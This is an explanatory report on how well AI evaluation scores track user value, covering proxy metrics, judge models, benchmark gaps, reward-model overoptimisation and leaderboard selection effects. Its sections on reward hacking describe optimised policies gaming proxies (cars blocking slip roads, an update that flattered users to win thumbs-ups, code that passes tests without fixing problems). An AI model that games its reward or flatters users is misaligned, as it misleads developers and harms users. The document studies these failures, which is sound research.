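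In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Their target was the number of daily active users in the last week of each 30-day experiment. Metrics that showed statistically significant changes more often tended to correlate less with the target. An early count of daily active users correlated best but showed significant changes least often.

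Zito and colleagues then combined several metrics into a weighted sum. They chose a Pareto optimal set of weights, meaning that no other set would improve either sensitivity or correlation without making the other worse. They tested this set on over 500 later experiments.

The combined proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the early count of users. When the target changed significantly, the proxy also did 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early count. The proxy and the target never moved significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, though they did in less than 1% of cases in other analyses.

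This is good evidence about direction, but it covers only experiments in which the target changed enough to detect. The early count of users changed significantly in at most 12% of the experiments, because 8.5 times that share can't exceed 100%. Zito and colleagues also assume that future experiments will resemble past ones, and they recalculate the weights every five or six months.

### The surrogate paradox

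Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure as a surrogate instead of waiting to count heart attacks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. The central condition is that the surrogate reflects the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome.

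Answers with the same quality score must be equally useful, whichever version of the system wrote them. Otherwise, a change to the system can raise the score but lower the outcome it is meant to track, even if the two are well correlated, which is called the surrogate paradox. For example, a judge model might mark each answer high or low while we record whether the user solves their problem.

| | Old version | New version |
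|---|---|---|
| Answers marked high | 50% | 70% |
| Users who succeed after a high mark | 90% | 70% |
| Users who succeed after a low mark | 20% | 10% |
| All users who succeed | 55% | 52% |

The correlation between mark and success is 0.70 for the old version and 0.55 for the new one, so for both, the mark is a useful guide to which answers will help. Yet the new version gets more high marks and helps fewer people. If the mark had met Prentice's condition, 69% of the new version's users would have succeeded. The mark may have failed the condition because the new version writes more confidently, which earns higher marks from the judge and makes mistakes harder for users to spot.

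The paradox can also arise when something else affects both the score and the target. For example, easy questions tend to get high scores and leave users satisfied, so scores would correlate with satisfaction across questions even if a change that raised scores did nothing for users.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In 1989 the trial found that two of these drugs raised the death rate.

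Past experiments can reveal a mismatch between scores and preferences only for the kinds of change developers have already tried. A score that correctly ranked a hundred changes to a model's knowledge could still give the wrong result for the first change to its tone.

### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Many coding benchmarks grade answers by running tests. Software maintainers also want readable code that fits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects.

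Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) and 47 human-written ones that their projects had accepted in the past. They said whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test results, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment is right if maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good changes but never approve a bad one. If they also approve some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high.

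Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

The gap matters to anyone who reads a score of 60% as the share of real problems a model can fix. It also varies between models, so it can affect their ranking.

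| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Far fewer acceptable changes than from 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | More changes that passed but didn't solve the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable changes than from 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

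Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both on the tests and in the maintainers' judgment. But Opus 4 had nine more passes than 3.7 Sonnet and almost no more acceptable code, and the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in something the tests don't measure. Test results can therefore be used to predict how maintainers would rank two models when the gap is wide, but not to rank the top three.

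METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a person would revise after feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so later ones may do better.

The study also found that maintainers' approval rose more slowly than the test results, by 9.6 points a year, but this finding is much less certain. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

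### A composite index and routine office work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Version 3.0 combined ten, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming. A model's score may not indicate how useful it would be to a firm that wants help with spreadsheets.

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) compares the index with KAMI, a benchmark of routine tasks such as finding files, extracting text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Most models attempted 4,560 items, and the data changed each time so that they couldn't rely on memorised answers. Twenty-four models have scores on both measures.

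The index and KAMI agree on the best and worst of these models. But Claude 3.5 Haiku comes second on KAMI and second to last on the index. Llama 3.1 70B comes fourth on KAMI, but only three models score lower on the index. Roig concludes that the index is an unreliable guide to everyday business tasks.

The paper's two sets of scores have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means identical order. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation would be 0.86. Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results raises any correlation, but most of the disagreement does come from these two models. The index score for Claude 3.5 Haiku was an estimate.

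This comparison warrants caution because Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created KAMI, and because KAMI is another benchmark rather than a record of anyone's choices. Small changes in wording can also affect scores a great deal. On one database task, a clearer column name and a hint to inspect the database first raised the average result from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. A firm that wrote better instructions might therefore find smaller differences between models than KAMI shows.

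Even so, the correlation supports using the index to draw up a shortlist, but not to pick the winner.

### Judge models and experts

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to create tasks from their own work, such as preparing legal documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared AI and human work without being told which was which. The comparisons took over an hour each on average, so OpenAI also trained a model to make them automatically.

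The automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This five-point gap may understate the grader's shortfall, because a grader could agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. If experts share the same standards and differ only through random mistakes, the noise-ceiling formula implies that a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. On the same assumption, this grader picks the better work about 75% of the time. The estimate is rough, because experts also differ in taste and some comparisons are harder than others.

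Agreement of 66% is a weak basis for deciding which of two reports to send to a client. Over hundreds of tasks, the grader could still rank systems correctly if its errors were balanced, but not if they favoured one system. The overall agreement rate doesn't measure whether the errors are balanced, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

Favouritism is a particular concern because the grader uses GPT-5, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and so may favour the kind of work that some of the models it grades produce. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a third party's notes on GDPval, reports that the grader agrees less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models. This evidence is second-hand, and lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism, since the extra errors could be for or against OpenAI's models. We would need to count how many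 there are of each.

Running each comparison in both orders wouldn't help if the judge rates one developer's style higher than experts do, because the style is the same in either position.

The experts' choices also combine several qualities, including appearance and accuracy. In this study, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A judge could agree with the experts fairly often and still rank these two models wrongly for a buyer who cares only about accuracy.

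### Metrics learned from a little feedback

Developers can fit a metric to the feedback they have instead of using a judge's general idea of quality. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this that starts with a description of the task and a small set of human ratings. A language model writes possible criteria, and the method adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48. A regression then finds which combination best predicts the ratings.

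Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of output. These are the values of Kendall's τ when both methods used the language model Qwen3 32B.

| What people judged | Ordinary judge model | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |

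AutoMetrics did better on all five, but the correlations are modest. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.382 would mean that the metric and the human ratings order 69% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.145 would mean 57%. These percentages are approximate because people could only accept or reject product descriptions and code suggestions, which creates many ties.

The method needs little feedback, since the results levelled off at about 80 ratings. On small datasets, however, the results can change a lot with the model used. Replacing Qwen3 32B with GPT-4o-mini lowered the correlation for travel plans from 0.365 to −0.034, but that dataset had only 72 plans and the uncertainty was large.

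These figures support the claim that AutoMetrics scores correlate with people's ratings of individual outputs. They don't show whether AutoMetrics would rank systems correctly, which depends on whether its errors favour particular systems.

### What programmers accept and what helps them

The code suggestions in the AutoMetrics study came from RealHumanEval, a platform on which programmers solved problems with help from different language models. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and studied more than 200 programmers. Models with better benchmark scores tended to make programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the gap in scores. But how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions didn't correlate with how productive the model made them.

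Even a metric that perfectly predicted which suggestions programmers accept might not identify the most helpful assistant. A programmer can accept a suggestion in a second and then spend ten minutes fixing it, or reject one that is unusable as written but points towards the right solution.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers working on projects they knew well. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising because, in its later study, many changes passed the tests but fell short of maintainers' standards.

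The trial was small and the tools are now old, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how AI affects programmers today. But it shows that satisfied users can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. Someone might still reasonably prefer a slower tool if it makes the work less tiring. For that person, acceptance could be a better measure of preference than speed.

### Usage and willingness to pay

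Usage shows what people choose, but they don't choose on quality alone. A model may have many users because it is free, comes with software their employer already bought, or was the first one they tried. A low correlation between scores and usage could therefore mean that the scores are poor or that users care about price and convenience.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions at the same price. Zito and colleagues tested proxies for daily active users this way. Their experiments were on a recommendation system, so they provide a method for testing AI quality scores but not evidence that such scores predict usage.

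We could measure willingness to pay by offering people a choice between two systems and varying the price difference until they switched. If the score were an ordinal index, they would pay more for the higher-scoring system. If it were exact in money terms, doubling the gap in scores would double the extra amount they would pay.

Zhu's list prices and comparison with Arena rankings don't meet this test because neither shows how much buyers would pay for better answers. GDPval values each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's typical wage, which measures labour cost rather than what a client would pay.

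### Closely matched systems

We can use Roig's figures to check whether agreement falls when systems are closer together. The 24 models form 260 pairs, excluding ties on the Intelligence Index.

| Gap on the Intelligence Index | Pairs | Same order on KAMI | Same order without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 points | 71 | 59% | 66% |
| 4 points or more | 189 | 81% | 95% |

The two outliers are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. With or without them, the index is much less reliable when two models' scores are close. Each model appears in many pairs, so these percentages are less certain than the number of pairs might suggest. But a buyer choosing between models three points apart would have learned little from the index about which does routine work better.

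AutoMetrics shows a similar pattern with individual outputs. When Ryan and colleagues deliberately made outputs worse, the metric scored the damaged version lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the same three kinds of task, the metric's correlations with people's ratings imply that it agrees with them on only about 66% to 68% of pairs. Part of the gap is because each damaged output was compared with its own original, which is easier than comparing answers to different requests. Detecting obvious damage is therefore weak evidence that a metric can choose between two competent answers.

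*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports the same tendency for GDPval's grader. The grader agrees with experts most often when judging weaker models, whose work is easiest to tell apart from a professional's.

Random error also makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute submitted GPT-5's work on 219 GDPval tasks for automatic grading, the model scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. If two models had independent margins of that size, a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be chance. Comparing the models on the same tasks would usually narrow the margin of error on the difference.

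More data can reduce random error but not bias towards one system. If users prefer one system to another by 52% to 48%, a developer needs about 4,900 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A judge model could make that many comparisons cheaply, but if its errors shifted more than two percentage points of the vote towards the system users like less, more comparisons would make the wrong result look more certain.

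## What happens when systems are optimised for the score

The tests in the previous section compared scores with people's choices between existing outputs. Developers also use scores to change what systems produce, which can make rare scoring errors common.

Suppose that for 99% of a model's replies, the score equals the reply's value to the user, which is spread evenly from 0 to 90. The other 1% cite invented sources and score 100, but are worth 0 to the user. Across all these replies, the correlation between score and value is 0.93. The developer then has the model write several replies to each prompt and sends the user the highest-scoring one.

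| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending invented sources | Average score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| 8 | 8% | 81.5 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 96.0 | 32.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 99.9 | 0.6 |

In this example, choosing the highest-scoring of eight replies helps the user a lot, but choosing from 500 almost guarantees a worthless reply, even though the average score of the chosen replies is nearly perfect. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Here the damage begins only past a certain point, so a developer needs to know how far it can safely optimise.

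### Scores that are always safe to raise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when raising a proxy can never lower its target. They compare policies, which set the probability of each action in each situation. A chatbot's policy sets the probability of each reply to each prompt. They call a proxy and its target hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy is higher for one and the target is higher for the other.

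They prove that over all policies, including those that act at random, very few proxies are unhackable. An unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the target does or give every policy the same value, which makes it useless. (The only other case is a target that values every policy equally.)

A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks all individual outputs correctly. Suppose replies A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the user and score 10, 4 and 0. A system that always gives B is worth 6 and scores 4. A system that gives A half the time and C the other half is worth 5 on average and scores 5. A developer who trained on the score could replace the first system with the second.

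Raising B's score to 5.9 wouldn't remove the problem. A system that gives A 59.5% of the time and C otherwise would average 5.95 in both score and value, so it would outscore a system that always gives B, even though B is worth 6. Given the scores for A and C, only a score of exactly 6 for B avoids the problem. The scores must therefore get the spacing between outputs right as well as their order, as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function does.

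The result is weaker if the developer can choose only from a limited set of policies. If the only options are to always give A, always give B or always give C, the original score is safe. A score that gives both A and B a 10 is also safe, because it treats them as equal but never reverses the user's order. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful proxy is unhackable even though its ranking differs from the target's. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that excludes sets where the policies differ only in how they mix the same two behaviours. For example, if three systems give A 0%, 50% and 100% of the time and C otherwise, any score must rank them in the user's order, in reverse order or as equal.

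Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time then scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0), although it is worth less (0.5 against 1).

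The theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies that come close to the highest possible score, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. Knowing that a safe proxy exists for a finite set of policies doesn't show that a particular reward model is one.

The definition is very strict, however, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Its proxy would give it no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that optimising a given score will do harm.

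### Staying close to the original system

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less demanding definition of reward hacking. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the target on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before it is optimised. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the target than the base policy did.

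In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic. The target was short journeys for everyone, and the cars were scored on a proxy, average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when optimised for speed, the cars learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway, which kept motorway traffic fast and left everyone behind them stuck.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly optimisation can turn out. If *r* is the correlation under the base policy, then:

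gain in value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far behaviour has moved. To calculate it for a chatbot's replies to one prompt, we square each reply's new probability, divide by its old probability, add up the results and subtract 1.

In the example of the invented sources, picking the best of eight replies gives a χ² of about 3.3, so the formula guarantees the user a gain of at least 19.5 points. The actual gain is 29.3. A system that always invented sources would have a χ² of 99, so the formula would allow a loss of up to 46 points. The actual loss would be 44.6.

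This suggests training a system to maximise its score minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. Developers already penalise distance from the original model, but they normally measure it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

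When training makes a rare output common, √χ² increases much more than the KL divergence. Suppose training makes a strange kind of reply appear half the time. If it previously appeared 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and √χ² is 4.9. If it previously appeared 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence is only 3.9, but √χ² is 50. The χ² penalty is therefore better at deterring outputs that the original model almost never produced, for which there is least evidence that the score is right.

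For systems that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they take in each. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin each time took actions similar to the original policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are the same.

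The table shows results by the target, where higher is better. The new penalty is the χ² version, applied to situations and actions together.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
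| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy alone seriously harmed results in every case. The new penalty has a clear advantage for glucose but not for the chatbot, where the advantage is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The researchers report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the target, which a developer could find only by measuring the target. In the chatbot test, the target was a larger reward model rather than people's judgments, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

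### How far to optimise

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against proxy reward models and tracked the score from a fixed "gold" reward model, which they used in place of human raters. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is:

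gain in gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). It falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the system is worse than before training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for this particular formula.

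The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

The argument treats the values of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs and provide no information about the rest. The best of *n* such draws is on average at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean, so *M* comparisons limit the average gain to √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations, however the developer uses them. If every output suits every prompt, the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of little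 more than a third for 500 times as much data.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters generate the comparisons, and trained much smaller proxies on them. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 replies and recorded the highest gold score this achieved. With the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart. √*M* explained only 80.3%. With larger proxies, √log *M* had a clearer advantage.

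The practical advice is to increase optimisation no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. But the gold standard was again a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. A larger reward model may share a smaller one's errors, and if so, these experiments understate how soon further optimisation makes results worse for real users.

### The signals behind the GPT-4o update

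The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that several favourable results can all fail to reveal the same problem. OpenAI released the update because it did well on benchmarks and in A/B tests, despite some expert testers' doubts.

Before the update, a user's thumbs-up may have been a reasonable sign of a good reply. Once training rewarded thumbs-ups directly, flattery became an easy way to get them, whether or not it helped the user.

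The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this because they also depended on how users reacted, and a second measure is a useful check on a score only if its errors are different. Benchmarks that check for correct answers could also miss it, since a model can flatter users and still answer factual questions correctly. The testers' doubts were less precise than either measure, but the testers were judging the model's behaviour as a whole.

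It isn't clear whether milder training on the clicks would have avoided the problem. If users liked the flattery from the start, training on their clicks rewarded the wrong behaviour at every stage.

### Picking the luckiest variant

Optimisation can inflate even an unbiased score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest-rated variant will, on average, look about 15 points better than it is. With two variants the expected excess is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20.

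If the variants differ in quality, choosing the highest scorer also finds better ones. Suppose their true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer of ten will appear about 22 points better than the average variant, and about 11 of those points will be real.

Singh, Nan and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let some developers test many private variants and publish only the best. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released its Llama 4 models. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

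*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputes the size of the effect. In one simulation, private testing raised scores by 100 points or more, but LMArena objects that this result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the simulation's designers chose. LMArena calculates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes come in. It also says that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer may test variants under a policy it published in March 2024.

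LMArena is right about the simulation. The paper's results are inconsistent: it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's figure of 11 points is what we would expect from 50 equally good variants with a standard error of about 5 points each.

But the criticism still applies when the margins overlap. The gap between the identical copies could easily be chance, and a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from such chance differences. New votes reduce this advantage, and the excess in a variant's combined rating roughly halves if it receives as many votes after release as before. LMArena said it would mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard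 and several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues found that replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a judge model and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the model's Arena rating would have risen. The result is still good evidence that developers can train for a particular kind of test without making a model much better overall.

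Variants of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the highest-scoring one benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that testing 27 variants calls for the same caution as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. They also checked 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses benchmarks instead of votes. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants.

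### When developers respond to the weights

Publishing a score changes what developers work on, so the question weights that best measure users' preferences may not be the best ones to publish. Haupt and colleagues model this as a game in which a benchmark designer announces how much each question counts, and a developer then decides how much effort to put into improving on each one.

With a single task, suppose the designer gives it a weight of *v*. We can measure effort by the average improvement it produces, *e*, and let the cost of that effort be *e*²/(2*x*). A higher *x* means the task is easier to improve. The result also varies by chance, with a variance of *s*, and the developer dislikes risk to a degree *r*. The developer then chooses *e* to maximise:

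*ve* − *e*²/(2*x*) − *rv*²*s*/2

The first term is the expected rise in the published score, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is the cost of risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives *e* = *vx*, so doubling the weight doubles the improvement.

If each point of improvement is worth *w* to society, the designer wants the largest total benefit after both costs. Substituting *e* = *vx* gives:

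*wvx* − *v*²*x*/2 − *rv*²*s*/2

This is highest when *wx* = *v*(*x* + *rs*), so the best weight is:

*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

For example, suppose *w* is 3, *x* is 2, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 4. The best weight is 6/4 = 1.5, half of what a point is worth, and the net benefit is 4.5. If the designer set the weight to 3, the full value of a point, the developer would work twice as hard, but the costs would use up the whole benefit. The best weight equals *w* only if the result has no noise or the developer doesn't mind risk.

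The best weights for steering developers can therefore differ from the weights in users' utility function. Two tasks that users value equally should get different weights if one is noisier or harder to improve. With many tasks, the formula must also account for work that improves several at once, so *x* and *s* become matrices.

Haupt and colleagues used the worker survey to measure the value of benchmark questions, and they also audited the questions for noise and for how easily models could improve on them. They estimated ease of improvement from models that had received different amounts of training. The cheapest way to improve was fine-tuning on example answers for 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35% and more of the initial training on text for 14%. The median cost of improving on a question in the last group was 29 times that in the first. Weighting all questions equally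 would therefore encourage developers to concentrate on what fine-tuning can fix.

HellaSwag asks models to complete a passage and includes deliberately tempting wrong answers. After adjusting for difficulty, it was about three times as noisy as MMLU. Noise was estimated by comparing copies of a model whose training differed only in its random choices.

The audit does not produce recommended weights, because Haupt and colleagues never combine the three measures or estimate *r*. They measured ease of improvement on a model with 4 billion parameters and noise on a model from a different family with 410 million. Both are far smaller than leading models, so the ranking of questions could be different for a leading model.

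A more basic limitation is that the theory treats every rise in performance on a question as a real improvement. A developer who trained on the test questions would appear to have found an easy way to improve, so the formula would give those questions more weight when they should get less.
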